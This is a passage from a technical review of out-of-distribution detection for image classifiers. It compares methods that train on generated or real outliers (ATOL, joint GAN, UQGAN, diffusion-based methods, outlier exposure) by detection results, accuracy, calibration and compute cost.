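$$\mathbb{E}_{in}[-\log P(y|x)] + \mathbb{E}_{aux\,ID}[-\log P(y|x)] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{aux\,OOD}[KL(U\,\|\,P(\cdot|x))] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{aux\,ID}[\ell_{align}]$$

5. After training, use the largest logit as the detection score.

The alignment loss carries the auxiliary task over to the real data. For an auxiliary ID image $\hat x$ with label $y$, it compares the feature vector $\phi(\hat x)$ with those of a batch $N$ of real images, of which the subset $N_y$ has the same label:

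$$\ell_{align} = -\log\frac{1}{|N_y|}\sum_{x\in N_y}\frac{e^{\phi(\hat x)\cdot\phi(x)}}{\sum_{x'\in N}e^{\phi(\hat x)\cdot\phi(x')}}$$

Suppose the batch holds two cats and two dogs, and the auxiliary image has the label "cat". If its dot product with each of the four is 0, the loss is 1.39. Raising the dot products with the cats to 2 lowers the loss to 0.82, while raising those with the dogs instead increases it to 2.82. Minimising the loss therefore makes the auxiliary image's features more like those of real cats, even if the image shows no recognisable cat.

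Step 1 is needed because separate latent regions can produce the same image. This could not happen if the generator preserved distances exactly, but a high correlation between latent and image distances does not rule it out, because it describes pairs only on average.

### What the argument for ATOL assumes

Zheng and colleagues argue that training the classifier to be unsure about the auxiliary OOD images is safe under two conditions. The first is that the classifier separates the auxiliary ID and OOD images perfectly, so their features do not overlap. The second is that the auxiliary ID features have the same distribution as the real ID features. If both hold, the auxiliary OOD features cannot overlap with the real ID features.

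If one auxiliary OOD image is an exact copy of a real horse image, the classifier must give both the same features, so the two conditions cannot both hold. The result therefore describes what successful training would look like but doesn't show that training can succeed when the outliers contain exact copies.

Most generated horses are not exact copies, and a classifier could learn to tell them from photographs by blur or odd textures. ATOL makes this shortcut less useful because the classifier must also accept auxiliary ID images from the same generator, so it has to find some other difference between the two auxiliary sets. GEN and UQGAN lack this safeguard because they label every decoded image as an outlier or a non-member of a class.

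### ATOL's results

For the CIFAR tests, Zheng and colleagues started from a trained WideResNet-40 and ran ATOL for ten epochs. They measured FPR95 on six OOD datasets for CIFAR and four for ImageNet. The averages, in per cent, were:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No outliers, largest logit | 33.5 | 71.3 | 71.5 |
| Joint GAN of Lee and colleagues | 55.6 | 76.7 | 85.5 |
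| ConfGAN | 31.6 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Method of Vernekar and colleagues | 26.7 | 73.5 | 72.5 |
| ATOL, untrained DCGAN | 20.8 | 65.7 | – |
| ATOL, trained DCGAN | 14.7 | 55.2 | – |
| ATOL, BigGAN | 8.6 | 36.7 | 51.8 |

On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the three earlier methods did worse than a network trained without outliers when that network used its largest logit as the score. When it used ordinary confidence instead, it got 78.4% on CIFAR-100 and 75.2% on ImageNet, slightly below most of the earlier methods. Zheng and colleagues blame mistaken generation for the poor ImageNet results and show examples, but they don't report how many samples showed ID classes.

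ATOL still beat all three earlier methods with an untrained DCGAN. A generator with random weights is very unlikely to contaminate the outliers with ID images, because it has never learned to draw them. Much of ATOL's advantage must therefore come from something other than protection against such contamination. Making both auxiliary sets with the same generator may contribute, as may the alignment loss, which also groups features by class.

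Removing parts of the method raised FPR95 considerably:

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 14.5 | 55.1 |
| Without alignment | 22.3 | 74.2 |
| Without the distance adjustment | 41.1 | 82.8 |
| Without the threshold $\tau$ | 87.6 | 92.9 |

The last row is hard to explain with the published settings. In a 64-dimensional latent space, a uniform draw from a cube 16 units wide has about a $10^{-57}$ chance of landing within 1 unit of any of the ten means in every coordinate. Uniform draws should almost never land in the ID region, so discarding those that do should make no difference. The failed version probably differed in more than the threshold, perhaps by drawing both sets from overlapping distributions.

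Moving the Gaussians further apart didn't always help either. As the coordinates of their means rose from 0.1 to 5, FPR95 on CIFAR-10 fell steadily from 23.3% to 14.5%. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 was lowest, at 55.2%, when the coordinates were 1, and rose to 62.5% when they were 5. Like Lee and colleagues, the researchers chose their settings using OOD data.

ATOL also did fairly well on near-OOD data. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, it accepted 42.8% of CIFAR-100 images, compared with 45.6% for CSI, the best of the three other methods in that test.

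### Filtering and what it discards

A simpler defence is to score each candidate outlier, which the classifier itself can do, and discard those that look like ID data. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for unlabelled photographs that include both ID and OOD images, and the same rule could sort generated images.

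Earlier methods for such mixtures grouped images into clusters. If one ID class dominated a cluster, they assigned that class to all the cluster's unlabelled images. They treated every other unlabelled image as an outlier. Early in training the features are poor, so many ID images stay in mixed clusters and are treated as outliers. These errors then worsen the features used for the next round of clustering.

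Peng and colleagues use two thresholds on the negative energy, which is high when the logits are large. After a warm-up period, they set both thresholds at quantiles of the labelled ID images' scores. Images that score above the upper threshold join the ID training set with the predicted class as their label, and those below the lower one become outliers. The method discards the images in between.

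Suppose the unlabelled set has 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD images, and the lower threshold is the 5th percentile of ID scores. About 50 ID images fall below it. If 600 OOD images do too, ID images make up about 8% of the outliers, compared with 50% of the whole set. Images that score between the lower and upper thresholds are discarded, including the ambiguous ID images and many near-OOD ones. If another 50 OOD images score above the upper threshold, the classifier trains on them as members of its own classes, even though these are its most confident mistakes and training on outliers was supposed to correct them.

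A distance filter has a similar weakness. *Can OOD Object Detectors Learn from Foundation Models?* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) replaces objects in photographs with unfamiliar ones, using GPT-4 to suggest them and Stable Diffusion to paint them. The method keeps a new object only if the cosine similarity between the detector's features for the old and new objects lies between two limits. The lower limit removes new objects that are easy to tell apart from the originals, and the upper limit removes those that are nearly identical to them in feature space.

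Liu and colleagues argue that the objects most easily confused with ID objects are the most useful for training, but the upper limit on cosine similarity discards the most confusable ones. If Stable Diffusion replaces a person with a mannequin and the cosine similarity is 0.97, the example would be very useful. If it generates another person by mistake, the similarity might also be 0.97, so the filter must keep both examples or discard both.

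A separate model can sometimes tell which generated samples are really out of distribution, as Grounding DINO did for the repainted cars of Ilyas and colleagues. RODEO, by Mirzaei and colleagues, uses CLIP for this. It adds noise to an ID image and guides a diffusion model towards a related label, such as "nail" for a picture of a screw, or a negative description, such as "broken screw". It then discards the generated picture if its CLIP similarity to the original label exceeds a threshold.

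That threshold is the average similarity between ImageNet images and the names of classes they do not show. Most of those pairs have little in common, such as a picture of a penguin and the word "screw". A picture of a nail probably scores above that average for the word "screw", and a picture of a broken screw almost certainly does. The filter, if applied strictly, would therefore discard many of the near-OOD pictures that Mirzaei and colleagues consider most valuable. A higher threshold would keep them but would also let through more pictures of intact screws.

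### Noticing the problem during training

Accuracy is a poor warning sign, because the ideal classifier keeps the same top class however many evenly spread copies it trains on. AUROC on far-OOD data can even rise. The following invented figures show how this might look for a ten-class network with $\beta = 1$:

| Measure | Before outlier training | Clean outliers | Half the outliers are copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
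| Accuracy on held-out ID data | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Mean confidence on held-out ID data | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Mean confidence on far-OOD data | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Mean confidence on uncovered near-OOD data | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In the last column, far-OOD images are still much easier to separate from ID images than before training, so a practitioner who tracked only far-OOD AUROC would see an improvement. But the classifier is now slightly more confident on near-OOD images than on ID images.

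A fall in ID confidence is not always bad, since the drop from 0.97 to 0.94 brings confidence into line with accuracy. It is a warning sign when confidence on held-out ID data keeps falling well below accuracy while far-OOD AUROC rises. This follows from the formula, but Zheng and colleagues' contamination test doesn't confirm it because the test reports only FPR95. It helps to check each class separately, since a problem confined to horses may barely change the average. It also helps to check before temperature scaling, which can raise confidence again without restoring the lost ranking.

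The size of the gap gives a rough estimate of the contamination. If calibrated confidence would be $a$ and the measured value is $m$, solving the formula gives

$$\beta c = \frac{a - m}{m - 1/K}$$

With $a = 0.94$ and $m = 0.66$, this is 0.28/0.56, or 0.5. The estimate could be too high because a real network may also lose confidence on ID images that are close to genuine outliers. A person can check the estimate for generated pictures by looking at a random sample. If 20 of 200 pictures show trained classes, the share is about 10%, plus or minus four percentage points. Outliers sampled as feature vectors, as in VOS, can't be inspected this way, so checking ID confidence matters more for them.

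## Accuracy, calibration and compute costs compared

Training on outliers can change the classifier's accuracy and calibration on ID data, even when none of the outliers shows a trained class. Producing them also takes time and memory.

### Why accuracy can fall or rise

The confidence loss doesn't change the ideal classifier's top class at any input. This assumes that the output at one input doesn't affect the output at any other. A real network shares its weights across inputs, so lowering its confidence on an outlier can also move the boundary between two real classes.

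A very simple classifier shows how. It takes one number $x$, computes a single logit $f(x) = wx + b$, and chooses class B if the logit is positive and class A otherwise. The two classes are equally common, with class A at −1 and class B at 1, and all the outliers are at 3. Without outliers the boundary is at 0. The penalty is zero only if $f(3) = 0$, which for a straight line would mean moving the boundary to 3. Minimising the confidence loss gives a compromise between the two:

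| $\beta$ | Probability of B at −1 | Probability of B at 1 | Probability of B at 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.64 |

At $\beta = 0.5$ the boundary reaches class B, and with any larger $\beta$ the classifier misclassifies class B. A network with hidden layers could remove the conflict by letting the logit rise at 1 and return to zero at 3. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty might reduce accuracy, but think it didn't in their tests because deep networks are so expressive.

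Even a large network has less room for error where outliers overlap with real data. For an input with true class probabilities of (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), the ideal logits of the top two classes differ by 2.9 if there are no outliers nearby. The gap shrinks to 1.2 where $\beta p_{out}$ equals $p_{in}$, and to 0.22 where $\beta p_{out}$ is ten times $p_{in}$. If noisy batches or unfinished training leave an error of 0.3 in one logit, the predicted class can change only in the last case.

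A reject class can make a classifier reject ID images even in the ideal case. At the same input, if ID and outlier data have equal densities and equal weights, the top class gets a probability of 0.45 and the reject class 0.50, so the classifier rejects an image it could have classified. The low weight that Vernekar and colleagues gave their outliers prevents this.

Accuracy can also rise, because outliers can act as a regulariser. If most aeroplanes in a small training set appear against blue sky, a network can learn to treat blue as evidence for "aeroplane" and then misclassify birds. Training on outliers with blue backgrounds discourages this. Outliers that overlap with the real data act more like mixing each label with a little of the uniform distribution, which stops the logits from growing without limit. Both effects should help most when the network would otherwise overfit.

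### Joint training on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

Lee and colleagues measured accuracy on the full test sets with their VGGNet. The results, in per cent, were:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 80.14 | 93.82 |
| Confidence loss, ordinary GAN | 80.27 | 94.08 |
| Joint training | 81.39 | 93.81 |
| Joint training with pull-away term | 80.60 | 94.05 |
| Confidence loss, real outliers | 80.56 | 94.23 |

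None of the four penalised versions lost meaningful accuracy. The 1.25-point gain on CIFAR-10 is weaker evidence of regularisation than it looks. With 10,000 test images, each accuracy has a sampling standard error of about 0.4 points, and the researchers reported each method's best test result. Adding the pull-away term reduced the gain to 0.46 points.

A classifier with a reject class, trained on real outliers, reached 79.61% accuracy on CIFAR-10, half a percentage point below cross-entropy. Training AlexNet with the confidence loss and real outliers lowered accuracy from 76.58% to 76.18% on CIFAR-10 and raised it from 92.14% to 93.77% on SVHN.

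Joint training also improved calibration. The ECE figures, in per cent over 20 bins, were:

| ID data and training | Before temperature scaling | After temperature scaling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 18.45 | 7.07 |
| CIFAR-10, joint training | 14.62 | 6.19 |
| SVHN, cross-entropy | 5.30 | 2.80 |
| SVHN, joint training | 5.13 | 1.39 |

The CIFAR-10 network was badly overconfident before joint training. If it was overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence was its accuracy plus its ECE (80.14 + 18.45, or about 98.6%), and joint training lowered this to about 96.0%. On that assumption, about a third of the improvement in ECE came from higher accuracy and the rest from lower confidence.

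Temperature scaling cut the ordinary network's ECE by 11.4 points, three times the effect of joint training, and needed no GAN or retraining. It is the better method to try first for someone who only wants better calibration on ID data.

### The UQGAN benchmark

Oberdiek and colleagues ran the main like-for-like test of the older methods to evaluate UQGAN. They used half the classes of each dataset as ID data and the other half as near-OOD data, alongside images from other datasets such as house numbers, clothing and handwritten digits. They re-implemented the competing methods and gave every method the same classifier architecture, LeNet-5 for MNIST and a small ResNet for the rest.

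The table gives accuracy and OOD detection AUROC as percentages. The one-vs-all baseline has the same sigmoid outputs as UQGAN but is trained without generated examples. The two oracles were trained on real images from the same OOD datasets used in the tests. One has a softmax output and is trained to give high-entropy predictions on outliers, and the other uses UQGAN's loss.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 AUROC | Tiny ImageNet accuracy | Tiny ImageNet AUROC |
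| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax | 82.42 | 72.52 | 56.12 | 67.68 | 36.06 | 61.53 |
| One-vs-all baseline | 82.82 | 72.52 | 50.90 | 62.99 | 35.18 | 55.19 |
| Joint GAN | 83.58 | 73.33 | 54.16 | 68.66 | 36.07 | 59.99 |
| GEN | 82.46 | 86.01 | 51.16 | 77.43 | 30.54 | 84.65 |
| UQGAN | 87.26 | 86.49 | 56.60 | 80.11 | 34.28 | 79.25 |
| Softmax with MC-dropout | 85.08 | 77.56 | 59.88 | 67.75 | 43.48 | 63.35 |
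| Ensemble of five networks | 85.43 | 74.24 | 62.36 | 74.29 | 42.48 | 67.76 |
| UQGAN with MC-dropout | 90.26 | 89.64 | 64.53 | 80.75 | 45.60 | 94.96 |
| Softmax oracle | 83.41 | 95.44 | 53.66 | 86.16 | 37.18 | 85.43 |
| One-vs-all oracle | 83.70 | 91.38 | 51.82 | 92.91 | 34.92 | 95.75 |

The joint GAN reduced accuracy only slightly here, but it also barely improved detection. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.8 points above softmax, whereas Lee and colleagues had reported gains of 20 points or more on the same ID dataset. Their ordinary network scored below chance, which left much more room for improvement. Tuning may also have contributed to the difference, because Oberdiek and colleagues used the recommended settings for the other methods but chose UQGAN's settings partly by using the OOD datasets in the test.

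The re-implemented GEN was almost exactly as accurate as the softmax network on five CIFAR-10 classes. Sensoy and colleagues had reported a seven-point gain for GEN on the same classes. GEN's accuracy was about the same in both studies, so the gain disappeared because the softmax network was more accurate than in the original study.

UQGAN was 4.4 points more accurate than the one-vs-all baseline on CIFAR-10, while training the same kind of classifier with real outliers raised its accuracy by only 0.9 points. Oberdiek and colleagues suggest that real OOD data may lie too far from the ID data to improve accuracy. The amount of training could also explain part of the difference, because UQGAN's classifier makes five updates on each batch, or 50,000 in total, and the paper doesn't give the baselines' training lengths. On CIFAR-100, the one-vs-all baseline was less accurate than softmax, and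 most of UQGAN's gain over that baseline only closed this gap.

### Separating dropout from generated data

Some of the accuracy that Oberdiek and colleagues credit to UQGAN comes from dropout. The "relative improvement of 33% in accuracy" they report on CIFAR-10 is a 33% reduction in errors, from 14.57% of test images with the ensemble to 9.74% with the dropout version of UQGAN. The table shows the effects on accuracy separately, in percentage points. The first column compares UQGAN with the one-vs-all baseline.

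| ID data | Adding generated examples | Adding dropout to UQGAN | Adding dropout to softmax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | +4.44 | +3.00 | +2.66 |
| CIFAR-100 | +5.70 | +7.93 | +3.76 |
| Tiny ImageNet | −0.90 | +11.32 | +7.42 |

On Tiny ImageNet, the generated examples alone made the classifier slightly less accurate, and the whole gain came from dropout. But dropout added more to UQGAN than to softmax on all three datasets, so dropout and UQGAN may work well together. Alternatively, dropout might suit sigmoid outputs better, which a one-vs-all network with dropout and no generated examples would have tested.

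The generated examples improved detection more than dropout did. They raised AUROC over the one-vs-all baseline by 14, 17 and 24 points on the three datasets, and dropout then added 3, 1 and 16 points. The 16 points on Tiny ImageNet came almost entirely from easy images. AUROC rose from 55.5% to 95.1% on clothing and from 61.7% to 99.8% on handwritten digits, but only from 59.2% to 62.0% on the unseen Tiny ImageNet classes.

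### What the accuracy buys

Most of GEN's AUROC gain over softmax in the CIFAR-10 test came from images of house numbers. The researchers pooled all the OOD images without balancing the datasets, so house numbers made up 43% of them. GEN's AUROC on house numbers was 98.4%, against 71.0% for softmax, and this accounts for 11.7 points of GEN's 13.5-point overall improvement. On the unseen CIFAR-10 classes, GEN was only about one point better than softmax.

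On Tiny ImageNet, GEN gained 23 points of AUROC but lost 5.5 points of accuracy. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, GEN accepted 39.7% of the OOD images and softmax accepted 92.5%. If the accepted ID images are about as easy to classify as the rest, GEN makes about 52 more mistakes than softmax per 1,000 ID images but wrongly accepts 528 fewer per 1,000 OOD images. GEN therefore makes fewer errors overall if more than about 9% of the inputs are OOD. The researchers had trouble with exploding evidence values in GEN and had to change its settings for different numbers of classes.

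That calculation assumes the test's mix of OOD images, most of which show house numbers, clothing or digits. On unseen Tiny ImageNet classes, GEN accepted 94.1% of images and softmax 93.2%. In a system that receives mainly images of that kind, GEN would lower accuracy without rejecting more of them.

Oberdiek and colleagues also measured how well each network's uncertainty separates its correct predictions from its mistakes on ID images, again as an AUROC. UQGAN beat softmax on CIFAR-10 (84.7% against 83.3%) but did worse on CIFAR-100 (73.6% against 80.7%) and Tiny ImageNet (71.9% against 78.6%). The one-vs-all baseline reached 76.2% on both CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, so the generated examples account for part of the gap. A user who wants to send doubtful ID predictions to a person would be better off with plain softmax on those two datasets.

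### Accuracy on stronger networks

The feature-space and diffusion methods have mostly used larger classifiers. Liao and colleagues list the accuracy of several methods beside that of BOOD, with all 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and with ImageNet-100 as ID data:

| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 79.04 | 87.64 |
| Joint GAN | 70.12 | 79.52 |
| VOS | 78.56 | 87.50 |
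| NPOS | 78.23 | 85.37 |
| Dream-OOD | 78.94 | 87.54 |
| BOOD | 78.03 | 87.92 |

Apart from the joint GAN, no method lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by more than about one point. On ImageNet-100, BOOD raised accuracy by 0.3 points and NPOS lowered it by 2.3. NPOS also replaces the ordinary classification loss with one that makes the classes compact, so its outliers may not have caused the drop.

The joint GAN lost eight to nine points, by far the largest drop in any of these comparisons. The paper that introduced the method reported a small gain on CIFAR-10, and the UQGAN benchmark found a loss of two points on CIFAR-100 and none on Tiny ImageNet. The method therefore seems sensitive to its settings. Possible causes of the drop include a large $\beta$ and a generator that mostly copies ID images, but accuracy figures alone aren't enough to tell which is responsible.

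These methods can't be fairly ranked against the older ones by accuracy. The softmax network in the UQGAN benchmark reached 56.12% on 50 classes of CIFAR-100, while the ordinary network in this table reached 79.04% on all 100, a harder task. UQGAN's classifier also trained on fewer images, because the researchers left out half the classes and set aside a fifth of the remaining training images for validation. Differences from each table's own baseline are not directly comparable either, because a weak network that overfits a small training set benefits more from regularisation. UQGAN's four-point gain on CIFAR-10 might therefore shrink or vanish on a larger network.

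### Calibration on ID data and on mixed data

A classifier that is well calibrated on in-distribution data can still be badly calibrated when its inputs include out-of-distribution images, because every class it predicts for those images is wrong. Improving calibration in one setting can worsen it in the other.

Apart from a constant, the penalty in the confidence loss equals the cross-entropy of outliers with labels drawn at random from the K classes. Minimising the loss therefore calibrates the network for a population with $\beta$ randomly labelled outliers for every ID input. In the three-class example with equal densities and $\beta = 1$, the confidence of 0.62 is too low for ID inputs, which the network classifies correctly 90% of the time. It is too high for an equal mixture of ID inputs and real OOD images, on which the network is right only 45% of the time because the OOD images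 have no correct class.

The best compromise depends on how common OOD inputs are. Suppose an ordinary classifier has an accuracy and a confidence of 94% on every group of ID images, and a confidence of 80% on OOD images. After outlier training, its accuracy stays the same, but its confidence is 90% on ID images and 20% on OOD ones. Extending ECE to the mixture, with every OOD prediction counted as wrong, gives:

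| Share of OOD inputs | Ordinary training | Outlier training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| 5% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 8.0% | 5.6% |
| 20% | 16.0% | 7.2% |

In this example, outlier training gives better calibration once more than about 6% of inputs are OOD. A standard ECE test uses only ID data, so it would show only the first row.

The MNIST results of Oberdiek and colleagues provide some evidence of the trade-off. Their ECE figures, in per cent over 15 bins, use ID data only:

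| Method | ECE | OOD detection AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax | 0.11 | 97.07 |
| One-vs-all baseline | 0.12 | 97.12 |
| Joint GAN | 0.16 | 98.15 |
| GEN | 1.98 | 97.78 |
| UQGAN | 0.15 | 98.03 |
| Softmax with MC-dropout | 0.83 | 97.69 |
| UQGAN with MC-dropout | 1.38 | 98.58 |
| Softmax oracle | 0.82 | 99.90 |
| One-vs-all oracle | 0.14 | 99.90 |

Training the softmax network on real outliers raised its ECE from 0.11% to 0.82%. Most of the 0.82% must be underconfidence, because the network misclassified only 0.21% of the ID images and overconfidence cannot contribute more to ECE than the error rate. GEN's error rate was 0.30%, so at least 1.68 percentage points of its 1.98% ECE must also be underconfidence.

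The one-vs-all oracle detected OOD images just as well with about a sixth of the calibration error, possibly because it doesn't have to represent unfamiliarity and ambiguity with the same softmax probabilities. On CIFAR-10, however, it had a higher ECE than the other oracle (8.85% against 7.53%) and a lower AUROC, so a separate score doesn't reliably remove the trade-off.

The generated examples barely changed UQGAN's calibration on MNIST. Dropout was probably the main reason for the dropout version's expected calibration error (ECE) of 1.38%, since it also raised the ECE of softmax. On the larger datasets, dropout seems to have helped. Oberdiek and colleagues report that the dropout version had the best ECE of all the methods on CIFAR-10 and the second best on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They conclude that there is no evidence that the generated examples harm calibration. That is reasonable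 for the basic version on MNIST, but the good results with dropout can't isolate the effect of the generated examples.

Initial calibration explains much of the difference between these results and those of Lee and colleagues. Their CIFAR-10 network was heavily overconfident, so lowering its confidence improved its ECE. The MNIST networks were already almost perfectly calibrated, so lowering their confidence could only make their calibration worse.

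Temperature scaling after outlier training can correct underconfidence on ID data, but the temperature below 1 that this requires also makes nearly uniform outputs on OOD images more confident, so some of the overconfidence on those images returns. With a temperature of 0.5, for example, (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) becomes about (0.47, 0.26, 0.26). An exactly uniform output stays uniform, because dividing equal logits by any constant leaves them equal.

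### Training costs

The methods differ more in how they spend computing time than the detection tables suggest:

| Method | Trained besides the final classifier | Outliers generated | Extra work per test image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint GAN | Generator and discriminator | A new batch at every step | None |
| GEN | Autoencoder, perturbation network and two discriminators | New perturbations of the training images | None |
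| UQGAN | Autoencoder, generator and critic | A new batch at every step | None, or 50 passes with MC-dropout |
| VOS | Small network on the energy | 10,000 feature vectors per class in each iteration, one kept | Almost none |
| Dream-OOD and BOOD | Image encoder | 100,000 images, made once | None |
| GOOD | First classifier to guide generation | 23,000 images, made once | Nearest-neighbour search for the combined score |

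Much of the extra computation in joint training happens in the classifier. If a forward pass, the activation gradients and the weight gradients each take one unit of compute per image, ordinary training takes three units per image. Joint training takes six units for a real image and a generated one, plus two more to pass the generator's gradient through the classifier to the pixels. The total of eight units is about 2.7 times the compute of ordinary training, not counting the GAN's own networks.

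Searching for good settings can take more compute than any single training run. Running all 126 combinations in Lee and colleagues' grid for 100 epochs each would take 12,600 epochs, compared with 600 for the six settings that affect cross-entropy training.

UQGAN's generator and critic are small because they work with latent codes. Each has three fully connected layers of at most 1,024 units. Training on an RTX 3090, a high-end consumer graphics card, took Oberdiek and colleagues about 50 minutes for MNIST, 3 hours for CIFAR-10, 3.5 hours for CIFAR-100 and 5.5 hours for Tiny ImageNet. They give no times for the other methods, so it is unclear how much of the training time the generated examples added.

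Dropout improves accuracy substantially and adds little computation during training, but it makes classifying each image much slower. The UQGAN version with dropout averages the outputs of 50 forward passes for every test image, compared with one pass for the basic version and five for the ensemble. Some of the accuracy gain may come from dropout's regularising effect during training, in which case fewer passes would keep much of it.

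Feature-space methods do not train a generator or produce images. For the 20-class object detector in VOS, the stored feature vectors take about 82 MB at four bytes per number, and the 10,000 candidates for one class take another 41 MB. GCOS must also pass its held-out images through the network once per epoch and find the principal directions of each class.

### The price of generating images

Diffusion methods use most of their extra compute before training the final classifier. If Stable Diffusion takes one second per image, generating the 100,000 images for Dream-OOD or BOOD takes 28 hours on one graphics card. At three seconds per image, it takes 83 hours. GOOD needs fewer than a quarter as many images, but each guided image takes longer to generate because the method computes gradients through the diffusion model and the classifier. GOOD saves time if a guided image takes less than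 about 4.3 times as long as an ordinary one.

Storage is a smaller problem. At 512 by 512 pixels, 100,000 uncompressed colour images take about 79 GB, or 0.3 GB when shrunk to CIFAR size. BOOD's saving of almost 3 GB in stored vectors therefore matters little for large images. Its search for features near a class boundary also takes little compute. For CIFAR-100, the search needs at most 5 million small steps, each on a vector of 768 numbers, and doesn't use the diffusion model.

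A researcher can reuse a fixed set of images for any number of classifiers with the same classes, while joint training has to start again for each one. If ten classifiers share one set, the 28 hours come to 2.8 hours each. These figures leave out the compute that Stable Diffusion's developers already used to train it.

Karzanov and Detyniecki question whether the extra computation is worthwhile. In their four near-OOD tests, the average AUROC was 84.6% for the energy score on a network trained without outliers, 85.8% for Dream-OOD and 93.5% for GCOS, which needs no diffusion model. NCIS, a successor to Dream-OOD that uses a normalising flow to choose where to generate images, reached 92.0%. They tuned both diffusion methods for each dataset, but at least one of the four tests seems to have been very small, so the 1.5-point gap between GCOS and NCIS could easily be chance. Dream-OOD's average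 gain of only 1.1 points is stronger evidence against the extra computation, since it required generating a whole set of images. Dream-OOD scored about 10 points higher than the network trained without outliers on coloured digits, but 9 points lower on dogs.

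## Generated outliers compared with real outliers and with none

Outliers can be generated or taken directly from collections of real images. An ordinary classifier may need none if its outputs or features already contain enough information to detect OOD inputs.

### Outlier exposure

In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich train a classifier with a large, varied set of real images as outliers. Their penalty differs from the one in the confidence loss only by a constant. They give it a weight of 0.5 and apply it while fine-tuning a trained network, usually for ten epochs.

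For CIFAR and SVHN classifiers, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web photographs. For TinyImageNet, they came from a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes. Over ten runs, average AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8% on CIFAR-10, from 73.1% to 87.9% on CIFAR-100 and from 64.9% to 92.2% on TinyImageNet.

The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. Using only 50,000 of the 80 million images made almost no difference, but a CIFAR-100 classifier trained with CIFAR-10's ten classes as outliers hardly improved. With CIFAR-10 as in-distribution data and CIFAR-100 images as outliers, the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 78.5% with ten outlier classes to 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50.

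The training outliers didn't have to resemble the test outliers. An SVHN classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers got better at rejecting emojis. ID images distorted with noise did not work as outliers, because the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected other OOD images no better than before. The off-manifold outliers of Vernekar and colleagues may have the same problem, since many of them are close to digits with faint noise added.

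### Real outliers and GAN samples

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested the joint GAN of Lee and colleagues, using its public code with default settings and a larger classifier, a WideResNet-40-4. Lee and colleagues had tuned on each test distribution, whereas here a single model faced all of them. The researchers then fine-tuned the GAN-trained network on real outliers. In the table, the "ID images rejected" rows give the share of ID images rejected at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD images. (The paper calls this FPR95, but it treats OOD images as the positive class, so its figures are not comparable with FPR95 elsewhere.)

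| Measure (%) | Ordinary training | Joint GAN | Joint GAN, then real outliers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, AUROC | 88.1 | 89.6 | 97.2 |
| CIFAR-100, AUROC | 67.2 | 69.3 | 77.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ID images rejected | 32.3 | 37.3 | 11.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ID images rejected | 66.6 | 66.2 | 49.0 |

Training on the GAN's outliers raised AUROC by about two points, and adding real outliers raised it by another eight or nine. The network in the last column was trained on both kinds and for about ten more epochs, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of real outliers. But the extra epochs are unlikely to explain a gain of that size, and networks trained with only real outliers did at least as well in the main experiments.

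The real outliers also had an advantage over the GAN's images because they came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection that also supplied both CIFAR datasets. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR images from their outliers, but other photographs of the same kinds of object, such as foxes, remained. A CIFAR-10 classifier could therefore have trained on many of the kinds of object in CIFAR-100.

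Hendrycks and colleagues didn't try GAN outliers for TinyImageNet, scenes or text, because a DCGAN couldn't generate them reliably. Diffusion models have since given much better results on CIFAR-100, although with different networks and tests. The 2018 result is therefore good evidence that varied photographs beat samples from a small GAN trained on the ID data, but weak evidence about diffusion models. Gao and colleagues warn that the distribution learned by their pretrained diffusion model may still limit the diversity of their outliers.

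### Scores computed after training

The alternative to training with outliers is to train the classifier in the ordinary way and then compute a better score than confidence. Such post-hoc scores include the energy of the logits and the distance from an input's feature vector to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the training features.

Scores based on logits, such as confidence and energy, can disagree with scores based on feature distance because the last layer ignores some information in the features. Suppose a network has three features and its last layer uses only the first two. Cats have features near (3, 0, 0), and a photograph of a carpet has (3, 0, 4). The carpet gets the same logits as a cat, and therefore the same confidence and energy, but its distance from the nearest cat is 4. Distance does not always work better, because it counts every feature, including those that vary for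 reasons unrelated to class.

Other scores, such as ReAct, modify the features first. ASH removes a large share of a late layer's activations and simplifies the rest. None of these methods changes the classifier's weights, so accuracy stays the same if the system predicts from the original logits.

### OpenOOD

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested about 40 methods under one protocol to compare the families fairly. For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD data are CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and the far-OOD data are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. The CIFAR-100 tests are the same, except that CIFAR-10 replaces CIFAR-100 as near-OOD data. A third benchmark uses 200 ImageNet classes and groups its OOD datasets into near and far by how difficult they are for detectors.

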